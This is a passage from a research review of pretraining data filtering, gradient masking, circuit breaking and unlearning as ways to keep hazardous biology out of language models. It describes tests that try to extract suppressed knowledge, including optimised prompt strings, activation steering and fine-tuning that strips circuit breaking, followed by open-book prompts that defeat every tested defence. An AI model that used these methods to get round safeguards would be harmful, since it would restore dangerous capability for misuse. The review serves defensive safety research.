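- Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
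- All remaining text trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Their first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain and a model of 64 million parameters. A filter that missed even a little of the Spanish text let the model learn a good deal of Spanish. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, gradient masking removed almost as much of the model's Spanish ability as a perfect filter would have. The masked model's English was slightly worse than a filtered model's, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

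They also let 20% of the Spanish through unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens:

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

If a filter had missed the same text, the model could have learned from all of it. Spanish is an easy test case, though, because almost every word identifies it as Spanish. Hazardous biology looks much more like the text around it, so the reserved parameters might not respond to it as selectively.

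In a second, harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, with one subject per article, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry still contained plenty of biology. They compared gradient masking with two filters, a narrow one that removed only biology articles and a broad one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

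The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. A negative figure means the method improved the model.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Similar percentage penalties for biology correspond to very different slowdowns. A 95% penalty means that an unfiltered model could reach the same performance with 5% of the compute, which is a 20-fold slowdown. The slowdown is 25-fold for the broad filter and about 100-fold for gradient masking.

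The estimate of a 100-fold slowdown is uncertain. Shilov and colleagues estimated it from a curve through four unfiltered models, the smallest of which used about 1.8% of the compute of the largest. A penalty of 99% is an extrapolation beyond that range. Any penalty from 98.5% to 99.5% would also round to 99%, so the slowdown could be between 67-fold and 200-fold.

Filtering preserved general knowledge better than gradient masking, because the filtered models trained on other articles in place of the removed ones. Gradient masking reduced general knowledge by 5%, though other parts of the paper give 6%. In the related sciences, it retained more than one filter and less than the other. The best evidence for gradient masking is that it kept much more medicine and chemistry than the broad filter while removing more biology. Results were similar when the researchers removed military topics instead.

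But two filters are a small sample of the possible ones. A better classifier could have removed only the medical articles that contained a lot of biology, or only the biological passages in them. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that cutting passages would have preserved more of the related sciences, but neither group compared token filtering with gradient routing. Shilov and colleagues' models were also too small for WMDP, so they judged them only by loss, which they acknowledge may not reflect what a model can do. When they fine-tuned the models on biology, those trained with gradient masking and those trained on filtered data resisted relearning it about equally well.

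Gradient masking could also produce the separate models for trusted users and the public that Rathi and Radford suggested, in a single training run. The developer would delete the reserved parameters only from the public model. With the settings behind the table, the trusted users' model would be weak in biology, because its compute penalty there was 85% before the deletion. Looser settings cut that to 30%, but they also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. That is only about an 8-fold slowdown, compared with 20-fold for leaving out the biology articles.

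## Testing whether the knowledge is absent or only hard to reach

A model that scores at chance on hazardous biology may never have learned the subject, or it may have learned it but fail to produce it because of the question's wording, the exam format or a safeguard. The difference matters most for an open-weight model, because attackers can keep trying new ways to extract any knowledge it has.

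Researchers look for hidden knowledge by attacking the model, which means trying to raise its test score without teaching it the answers. If the score rises a lot, the model probably contained more knowledge than the ordinary test showed. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better one might have worked. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own attacks and think others could probably extract more from their models. Still, a model whose score stays low under many different attacks is more likely to lack the knowledge than one that has only done badly on the ordinary test.

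For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered baseline, which had certainly been trained on the hazardous text. Circuit breaking trains a small number of added parameters in several of the model's layers. These leave the activations roughly unchanged on ordinary text but turn them in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, which scrambles the information that later layers use. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the activations to bring out unwanted answers and train the model to withhold them despite the disturbance.

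In both versions, the model had the knowledge before the safeguard was applied. An attack that can't recover it from such a model is a poor test of whether a filtered model has any.

### Example questions and altered activations

The simplest attack is to put example questions and their correct answers into the prompt before the test question. O'Brien and colleagues used 16. The examples show the model what kind of answer is expected, but 16 facts can't supply the answers to hundreds of other questions, so any large rise in score has to come from knowledge the model already had or from better test-taking skill.

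With the example questions in the prompt, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered baseline. The models with circuit breaking scored even lower, although they had been trained on all the hazardous text. A low score under this attack therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, and example questions are a weak test for hidden knowledge, at least when a safeguard is actively suppressing it.

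When the researchers instead added an optimised string of characters to the prompt, the ranking reversed, and the filtered models resisted this attack better on average than the models with circuit breaking.

An attack can also change the model's activations directly instead of the prompt. The researchers searched for a change that would make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change while it answered the test questions. In principle, this could bring out knowledge that no prompt would.

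The filtered models resisted the attack on the cloze test and did better than the models with circuit breaking. But the attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions, where circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted it better. This was the only tampering test in which filtering was not the most resistant defence.

If the altered activations had made facts about viruses accessible, the cloze score should have risen too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the change instead taught the model general techniques for answering multiple-choice questions. This is plausible because the exam still contains clues even without its shortcut questions. But the cloze test doesn't detect all of a model's knowledge, so part of the rise in the multiple-choice score could reflect knowledge of biology. Repeating the attack with only the answer options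 visible would help settle this. If the score rose just as much without the questions, exam technique would be the better explanation.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning showed a much clearer difference between the two defences. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on encyclopaedia text unrelated to the hazardous biology, using the same procedure as in their later attacks with biology papers. Since this text couldn't teach the hazardous facts, a large rise in scores on the hazardous questions would mean the facts were already in the model.

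Models with circuit breaking quickly regained their hazardous knowledge after training on unrelated text. The filtered models' scores on questions testing that knowledge didn't change.

This is the experiment's best evidence that the two kinds of model scored low for different reasons. It also fits earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote, in which Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Circuit breaking seems to be a wrapper of this kind, which ordinary further training wears away, whereas filtering leaves no wrapper to remove.

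Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and doing so could remove circuit breaking by accident. Someone who wanted to remove it deliberately wouldn't need any specialised text.

In the filtered models, the test could miss facts learned only weakly, because encyclopaedia articles on unrelated subjects may be too far from virology to bring them back. The exam-practice experiment has the same problem, because the researchers screened biology out of the practice material. Fine-tuning on harmless biology, such as plant genetics, would be a more demanding test, because it would train the model on the vocabulary and basic concepts without supplying the hazardous facts.

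The failed experiment with false papers comes closest to testing whether the knowledge is absent or only hard to reach. Those papers often raised scores on hazardous questions. Exam clues may explain the rise, but a model with faint knowledge of the subject might have improved in the same way.

### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

In their longest attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the hazardous subject itself, making two passes through WMDP's collection of hazardous papers, for a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps (parameter updates). They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the parameters and twice changing only a small set of added parameters. The ten earlier studies they list for comparison stopped after 8 to 3,000 steps, and most safeguards added after pretraining fail within a few hundred.

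The filtered models were the most resistant to this attack. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models outperformed the best post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. They plot the scores as curves but give no table of final values. They describe the filtered models' performance as "unchanged" after fine-tuning on the encyclopaedia text, but call the models "resistant" after fine-tuning on the biology papers, which could mean their scores rose somewhat.

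Any improvement after fine-tuning on the papers is hard to interpret, because the papers contain the missing knowledge. Even a model that had never seen any virology would do better after training on them. A higher score could mean that fine-tuning brought out knowledge the model had learned from text the filter missed, that it taught the model something new, or both.

The speed of the improvement suggests whether a model already had the knowledge. If it did, a small adjustment should be enough to bring the knowledge out and its score should jump early, whereas a model that has to learn the facts should improve slowly. The filtered models behaved much more like models that had to learn.

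The filtered models may have learned slowly partly because the attack used so little text. The filter removed an estimated 42 billion tokens from pretraining, while the attack supplied about 150 million unique tokens, or 0.4% as much, though this text was much more concentrated. Pretraining data may also include the same fact in a paper, a news story and lecture notes, which probably teaches it better than training on one paper twice.

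Rathi and Radford measured relearning more directly in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, again using medicine. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues released alongside WMDP. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered baseline did, and counted the tokens this took. For each model, they used whichever version of this fine-tuning attack worked fastest. The table gives the results for models with 1.8 billion parameters.

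| Method | Medical text needed to match the baseline, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Loss masking | 3 times as much |
| Token removal | 13 times as much |

RMU was the easiest to undo, even though the RMU model was substantially worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text before the attack. Its error dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. Such an early drop would be expected if the RMU model had kept its medical knowledge.

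The factor of 13 applies only to token removal. O'Brien's group and Chen's group both removed whole documents, and in Rathi and Radford's test, document removal was only 1.5 times as hard to undo as unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues, however, report a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering. The experiments differ in many ways, including model size, unlearning method, subject and filter strictness.

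The two groups also measured success differently. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict them well, before it can answer exam questions about them. Rathi and Radford might therefore have found a larger advantage for document filtering if they had tracked exam scores. Document filtering lasted longer than unlearning in both experiments, but neither experiment alone shows how much harder it is to undo.

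In both experiments, the models were fine-tuned on text that could teach what the test measured. To distinguish learning new knowledge from recovering suppressed knowledge, researchers could fine-tune a model on some hazardous facts and test it on others that don't follow from them. A model that had learned the whole subject but was only suppressing it should improve on both sets, while one that had never learned it should improve mainly on the facts it was fine-tuned on.

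Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran a similar test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They removed viral proteins and their close relatives from the pretraining data, then tested how well 3-billion-parameter models could rank mutations by their measured effects in laboratory assays. On viral assays reserved for testing, the filtered model's rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance) began 0.116 below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning both models on results from other assays narrowed the gap to 0.091 when those assays covered only non-viral proteins, and to 0.063 when they included some viral ones. Non-viral fine-tuning closed 63% of the distance to the unfiltered model's original score, but the unfiltered model improved as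 well, so the gap between the two shrank by only about 22%. They also trained the filtered model for 5,000 extra steps on the withheld viral sequences. When this "recovered" model and the unfiltered model were both fine-tuned on the mix of viral and non-viral assays, their scores on the viral test assays were within 0.001 of each other, but this is not evidence of hidden knowledge because the recovered model had been trained on the missing data.

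If fine-tuning brings a filtered model up to the baseline's original score, the filtered model has become as capable as the baseline was, which is what someone worried about misuse needs to know. To find out whether filtering still has an effect, researchers have to fine-tune the baseline in the same way and compare the two models again.

### How much resistance 10,000 steps represents

O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, so their experiment doesn't show how many steps it would take to undo the filter. Maiwald and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted an attack of that length.

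O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps very many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 already has the hardware, code and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra would cost little. They think good training text would be harder to obtain. From the cost of creating WMDP, they infer that collecting suitable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate is rough, because the money spent on WMDP also paid for experts to write and check exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect than the relatively harmless papers in the experiment, but an attacker with one narrow goal might need much less of it. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well it works.

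All these tests also infer what a model contains from how it behaves. Examining its parameters and activations for traces of the missing facts would be more direct. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few researchers have studied how deep and shallow ignorance differ inside a model, and they released their models partly so that others could study this.

### Supplying the answer in the prompt

Besides lacking the facts, a filtered model might be too unfamiliar with virology to follow a passage about it, which could also explain a low score. O'Brien and colleagues checked this with the 1,000 questions Claude had written from paper abstracts. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question and its options. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

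The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so they could read the passage, understand enough of the question to find the relevant part, and choose the right option. This makes it less likely that the exam format or unfamiliar vocabulary caused their low scores on the ordinary tests, where they lacked the information they needed.

It is unclear how much understanding this took, because O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions in two ways. In the main text, they say they wanted questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Their instructions to Claude, printed in an appendix, asked for challenging questions that needed deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If the questions were trivial, the models may have mostly matched words in the options to words in the abstract, but if they were hard, the filtered models had kept considerable ability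 to reason about hazardous biology. Giving non-experts the abstracts and sorting the questions by how well they do would show which description is closer.

Filtering offers no protection when the prompt contains the hazardous information or when a model can find it with a search tool. Circuit breaking did better on the open-book questions. Models with this safeguard often failed to give the correct answer even when the prompt included the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text from any source. The same disruption would presumably hinder a vaccine researcher who wanted a summary of a virology paper.

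Because the two defences fail against different attacks, O'Brien and colleagues also combined them by applying circuit breaking to their filtered models. The combination resisted example questions and altered activations better than filtering alone, and it blocked the open-book attack. It may have slightly improved resistance to fine-tuning on biology papers, but most of that resistance came from the filter.

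No tested defence, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book questions. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, so the model can process hazardous text normally again, and the open-book passage then supplies the facts that the filter had kept out. The attacker doesn't have to teach the model the subject, which was the slow part of the earlier attack.

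A company that keeps its model's parameters private can prevent unwanted fine-tuning by controlling who may train the model. It might also benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

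## Extrapolating to larger models

Neither O'Brien's group nor Chen's group compared models of different sizes, so their experiments can't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Commercial models are far larger. Training one of O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 3.1 × 10²² operations. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the best current estimate for pretraining a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) near 5 × 10²⁶, a figure they take from the AI company xAI:

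5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²² ≈ 16,000

The estimate dates from 2025, so newer models may exceed it. Researchers without a large company's budget can't run a filtering experiment at that scale, but they can train small models of several sizes, with and without a filter, and see whether the filter's effect grows or shrinks as the models get larger.

### Converting a difference in loss into compute

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared models of different sizes by their loss on medical papers, because even unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for medical exams.

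A gap in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they converted it into compute, in three steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss in the forget domain against the compute each one used.
2. Train a filtered model and measure its loss on the same text.
3. Find the point on the unfiltered curve with the same loss, and read off the compute.

The effective-compute slowdown is then

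slowdown = compute of the filtered model ÷ compute of the equally good unfiltered model

(The formula in their appendix has this ratio upside down, so a slowdown of 100 would come out as 0.01.)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute lowers an unfiltered model's loss on medical text by 10% but a filtered model's by only 5%.

| Compute used | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered compute for the same loss as the filtered model | Slowdown |
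|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.24 | 3.79 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 31 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.92 | 3.60 | 10¹⁸ | 100 |
| 10²¹ | 2.62 | 3.42 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 326 |

The filtered model reaches a loss of 3.60 with 10²⁰ operations. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10¹⁸, so the slowdown is 100-fold.

The slowdown grows from row to row because the filtered models improve more slowly. If the unfiltered loss follows the curve A × C^(−a), where C is compute, and the filtered loss follows B × C^(−b), then

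slowdown = (B ÷ A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

When b is smaller than a, the slowdown keeps rising as long as neither curve bends. Under the same condition, researchers can use the two slopes measured on small models to predict the slowdown for a larger one.

The example also shows that a moderate difference in loss can correspond to a very large slowdown. At 10²⁰ operations, the filtered model's loss is 23% higher than the unfiltered model's. If it were 37% higher, the slowdown would be a factor of 1,000.

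### The trend up to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. Both token filtering and document filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest models, document filtering slowed learning on medical text by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000.

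The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. The researchers followed the usual recipe for spending compute efficiently, which is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Compute then rises with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest:

(1,816 ÷ 61)² ≈ 890

An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be well below the smallest baseline described, so this figure seems to come from extending the curve beyond its lowest point. If so, the safer conclusion is that the largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with a 900th of its compute, which is still a very large effect.

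Filtering also works less well when it starts late. In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start.

Another problem, labeling the data, could appear only at the frontier. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. They point out that such labelers become harder to find as the trained models grow, and a company training the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data.

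### From loss to usable ability

Token removal's slowdown of 7,000 is more than 200 times as large as a slowdown of 30, but lost ability isn't proportional to slowdown. By the same rule about compute and size, a 1.8-billion-parameter model with a slowdown of 30 predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With a slowdown of 7,000, it does about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. Models of either size are too small to pass a medical exam, and the models from both kinds of filtering scored around chance on the two main exams.

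The difference was also much smaller in Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests, where undoing token removal took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering. Loss can also overstate a model's lack of knowledge, because a few unfamiliar words in each paragraph can raise the average loss a lot even if the model could follow the passage.

At the frontier, the concern is that even a large slowdown might leave too much knowledge. Suppose a company filtered the data for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations:

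| Slowdown | Compute of the equivalent unfiltered model | Compared with O'Brien's models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 530 times as much |
| 7,000 | 7.1 × 10²² | A little over twice as much |

With a slowdown of 30, the filtered model could still know a great deal about the forget domain, whereas with a slowdown of 7,000 it would know roughly as much as a model slightly better than O'Brien's baseline. Both slowdowns would be larger at this scale if the trend continued, but nobody has measured them anywhere near it.

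Even this comparison is too favorable to filtering, because an unfiltered model trained with little compute is also bad at other tasks, such as reading, planning and arithmetic. A filtered frontier model would be very good at these tasks and might do much more with the same limited knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt, which a search tool could supply. They call for testing this on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

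### Returning the missing text

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested how quickly a model catches up once it is trained on the text it was missing. They removed astronomy, the programming language Rust, or Chinese from the training text of models with 20 million to 300 million parameters. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 97% of the Rust removed. Then they continued training each model on the unfiltered corpus.

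They measured accuracy on words and symbols in each subject that a model can predict only if it knows the subject. Before the text returned, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted 52% of the Rust terms correctly, against 76% for the unfiltered model. It closed much of this gap very quickly:

| Share of the gap closed | Tokens read after the return | Tokens the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy | Ratio |
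|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.20 billion | 3.4% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.59 billion | 13% |

Only about one token in 450 was Rust, so the model closed half the gap after reading about 21,000 Rust tokens. But it had already read about 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter missed. If these count too, it needed 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model to close half the gap, and 18% to close nine tenths.

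The smaller models had no such head start, because the researchers had removed every document they could identify on the chosen subject. Eleven of the twelve still closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% as much text on the subject as an unfiltered model had needed. But these runs were short, and only one model closed three quarters of the gap before its run ended.

The ability to write working code returned much more slowly than the ability to predict Rust terms. Marosi and Antal gave the 7-billion-parameter model 212 programming tasks and checked how many of its answers compiled as valid Rust.

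| Tokens read after the return | Answers that compiled |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 7.9 million | 20% |
| 63 million | 17% |
| 126 million | 20% |
| 252 million | 29% |
| 500 million | 37% |

The unfiltered model's code compiled 45% of the time at the start of this period and 41% at the end. After 63 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting Rust terms, but its code compiled no more often than before. It eventually caught up most of the way, after extra training equal to 13% of its original run. A reader who saw only the first table would think it had recovered far sooner.

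This experiment extends the evidence to a model with more parameters, but not to one with more training compute. The model was trained on only 3.9 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter, while O'Brien's models of nearly the same size were trained on 550 billion. By the standard formula, its training used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than half as many as Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models.

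### Why a more advanced model may relearn faster

In Marosi and Antal's results for whole subjects, the share of text needed to close half the gap had no clear trend between 20 million and 300 million parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter result was within the range predicted from the smaller models. These results don't support the abstract's claim that relearning takes fewer resources for more advanced models.

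The evidence comes from narrower skills. In their main experiments, Marosi and Antal withheld one skill at a time with a method close to Rathi and Radford's loss masking. For example, they trained models on records of chess games, but did not train them to predict the moves players made when in check. Those moves remained in the input.

They compared models at the same background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld skill. This separates the effect of the missing examples from the model's general progress. For chess, they could then predict how a model would do if it learned from only a fraction f of the examples:

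odds with a fraction f = f × odds with all examples + (1 − f) × odds with none

The odds are the probability of a legal reply to check divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king in danger. To take invented numbers, suppose the odds are 20 with all the examples and 0.5 with none. A model that learned from a tenth of them would have odds of

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.45

which means that it would prefer a legal reply 71% of the time, against 95% with all the examples and 33% with none. If real filters behaved like this, one that missed a tenth of the hazardous text would leave much of the ability in place.

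The formula predicted the chess results closely, and the results for country capitals in 7-billion-parameter models fairly well. It was much less accurate for most of the other skills tested, so it isn't a general law of filtering.

As the chess models improved, the odds of success grew fivefold for those trained with all the examples but by only half for those trained with none. The withheld skill therefore fell further behind, as medicine did in Rathi and Radford's larger models. But once the researchers returned the missing examples, the more advanced models learned the skill with less data, and the same was true of capitals. The table shows how much text two 7-billion-parameter models needed after the examples were returned, as a share of what a normally trained model had needed to reach the same level.

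| Training before the return | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,793 steps | 15% | 22% |
| 8,192 steps | 11% | 12% |
| 12,817 steps | 1.8% | 1.1% |

When the examples returned earlier than this, neither model reached the target level before the test ended.

Marosi and Antal checked whether the advanced models had just become faster at learning anything. They taught one of them a scrambled list that matched each country to the wrong capital. This took 12 times as much text as teaching the true list when they started from the last point in the table, but only 1.3 times as much from the start of training. The model must therefore have already learned something about the true capitals. This is less surprising than it would be after real filtering, because the names were still in the text it read.

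They found that among pairs of models that scored near the bottom on the withheld skill, the one with the higher score relearned it faster only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The performance of a normally trained model at the same stage predicted the order correctly 85% of the time. This is their most worrying result for anyone testing a filtered model, because two filtered models could both score at chance on hazardous biology, and the more advanced one could still be much easier to teach.

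### Whether the two studies conflict

Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better at larger sizes, and Marosi and Antal found that more advanced models can recover a withheld skill with less data. Both can be true, because they measured different things. The slowdown measures how far behind a filtered model is before it gets the missing text, and a larger model can be further behind at that point yet need less of the text to catch up.

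Rathi and Radford's larger models had larger slowdowns, but they also needed less medical text, as a share of their pretraining, to match the unfiltered baseline. Marosi and Antal attribute both trends to general progress. As models improve, the normally trained model's lead on the withheld skill grows, while the filtered model acquires more of the surrounding knowledge that makes the skill easy to learn. This explanation is plausible because it fits the direction of both trends, but Marosi and Antal didn't use it to calculate the size of the medical slowdowns.

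Marosi and Antal's findings are harder to reconcile with O'Brien's. They note that O'Brien's fine-tuning attack used text equal to just 0.055% of pretraining, whereas their Rust model was trained on up to 13%, so O'Brien's models may have resisted only because the attack was short. But O'Brien's attack supplied 400 times as much text on the missing subject. All 305 million of its tokens were on the hazardous subject, whereas only a tiny part of the text returned to the Rust model was Rust. That model had been trained on about 760,000 Rust tokens when it closed nine tenths of the gap.

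Rust may have come back more easily for three reasons. First, it resembles other programming languages that were still in the corpus, and the filter had let some Rust through. Second, predicting Rust terms may be easier than answering exam questions about viruses, as the slow recovery of working code suggests. Third, Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary pretraining, while O'Brien's group fine-tuned finished models. Repeating the Rust experiment with hazardous biology would remove the first and third differences, and O'Brien's models are available for comparison.

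### Whether a capable model could work out what is missing

A capable model might recover some of the filtered knowledge even if nobody gives it the removed text. It could learn from traces that the filter missed or infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data. If larger models are much better at this, results from small models make filtering look safer than it is.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn from traces of a subject in their training data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was trained on English documents with only occasional fragments of French, but could still produce basic French when prompted. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models learn more from text that quality filters usually discard. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions of a web corpus than on the unfiltered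 one. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered corpus, given enough passes through the text. The discarded text was mostly poor or irrelevant, not hazardous, and the researchers measured general prediction. Still, a large model might learn something from a fragment of virology that is useless to a small one.

Chess gives a cleaner test of whether models can infer filtered knowledge from the remaining data. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs, then showed them positions with a king in check. The legal reply these models ranked highest matched the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. The filtered models had evidently learned a lot about good replies to check from games that contained none.

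The filtered models were much worse at predicting legal moves. The smallest gave legal replies to check a total probability of 45%, and the largest, with 17 times as many parameters, gave them 52%. Models trained on all games gave them 85% to 91%. The filtered models therefore learned part of the missing skill, and larger ones learned slightly more, but none reliably followed the rule that a player in check must get out of it.

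Learning one part of the skill didn't always help with another either. Training the smallest model on replies to knight checks, which a player can't block, made it much better at those positions but slightly worse at positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

A developer could respond by removing neighbouring subjects as well. When Marosi and Antal also withheld moves from related positions, where a careless move would expose the king, other training contributed 63% less to the skill. Withholding random positions reduced that contribution only roughly in proportion to the number withheld. In biology, though, the neighbouring subjects are the ones researchers and doctors most want a model to know.

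Chess may also be an unusually easy case for inference, because the rule about check follows from how the pieces move, and the models had seen millions of moves. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best for precise facts, such as the effect of a particular mutation. Such facts often depend on details that scientists learned only by experiment, so they would be harder to infer than general principles or the order of steps in a common laboratory method.

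Neither study tested models that reason at length before they answer. The chess models chose each move in a single step. A frontier model can work through a problem for many pages, check its own conclusions and look things up, so it might reconstruct far more of the filtered knowledge than these experiments suggest.

Rathi and Radford have a partial answer to this. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to do much of its reasoning about the subject in writing, which would give monitoring software more chances to notice and stop it. That would help a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the monitoring out.

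## Judging whether the tests measure danger

Filtering for safety is worthwhile only if it makes harm more difficult to cause. The filtering experiments measured exam scores or how well a model predicts scientific text, and none measured this difficulty. A reader still has to judge whether a lower score means that a person in a laboratory would find it harder to cause harm.

### A filter and an exam built from the same papers

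O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the papers that accompany WMDP, some of which were also sources for the benchmark's questions. The filter could therefore be better at removing the answers to WMDP's questions than at removing hazardous knowledge in general.

Suppose the filter catches 98% of documents on the subjects in the exam, but only 70% of documents on equally hazardous subjects that the exam leaves out. The filtered model might then score close to chance even though 30% of the documents on the omitted subjects remained in its training data. The score wouldn't show this, because the exam has no questions on those subjects.

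The keyword list suggests how this could happen. A random sample of 100 of its terms includes broad ones, such as "viral evolution" and "inactivated vaccine", that appear in many kinds of papers. The sample also includes "kc207813", which looks like the database number of a single genetic sequence. That term can only help flag the paper it came from and the few others that mention the sequence.

The overlap is probably less serious than it sounds. If each question came from one paper, at most 1,273 of the 24,453 hazardous papers, or about 5%, were sources for the exam. The keyword list also caught 98% of the hazardous documents among those the researchers had set aside to check the filter, so its terms weren't just matching the papers they came from. The researchers limited their tuning of the classifier to avoid fitting it too closely to their data. The keyword list removed about 34.5 million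 pretraining documents, far more than 1,273 questions could be about, so it must have caught plenty of hazardous text that the exam doesn't cover.

However, the held-out papers came from the same collection, so testing on them only shows that the filter works on similar papers. Outsiders can't easily check whether the filter did best on questions whose source papers it was trained on, because Li and colleagues didn't publish each question's source paper.

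Experts who had seen neither the papers nor the filter could write a proper held-out test from other sources, such as textbooks and laboratory manuals, and run it on O'Brien's existing models. Researchers could also build a filter from papers on five of WMDP's six biology topics and test the model on the sixth. That would not require a new test, but it would require another pretraining run.

The breadth of WMDP may also make filtering look more effective than it would be against a real danger. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the research so far that filtering can give durable protection when it removes a whole scientific domain, but not when it targets a niche topic. WMDP covers a wide area of biology. Someone planning an attack may need only a few specific facts, and a low average score across the whole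 area doesn't show that the model lacks those facts.

### Knowing facts and doing laboratory work

Even an independent exam would leave out much of what laboratory work requires, such as planning an experiment, working out why it failed, and handling the equipment. Krishna and colleagues tested two generations of Amazon's models on both facts and procedures:

| Test | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
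|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Choose the correct fact | 82% | 84% |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the right correction for an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find and correct an error without being given options | 10% | 23% |

The newer model was barely better at recalling facts, but it solved more than twice as many of the open-ended problems. A developer who looked only at WMDP would have missed most of the improvement. Conversely, filtering might greatly reduce a model's recall of facts but have much less effect on its ability to find a mistake in a procedure. None of the filtering experiments on hazardous biology tested this.

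These exams also test a model alone, but the worry is about a person using one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use the internet and several leading models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Two of the tests covered practical laboratory knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test is about troubleshooting virology experiments, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is about working with the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts.

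| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Across all the tests, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The effect is still large, although only ten people produced the novice scores in the table.

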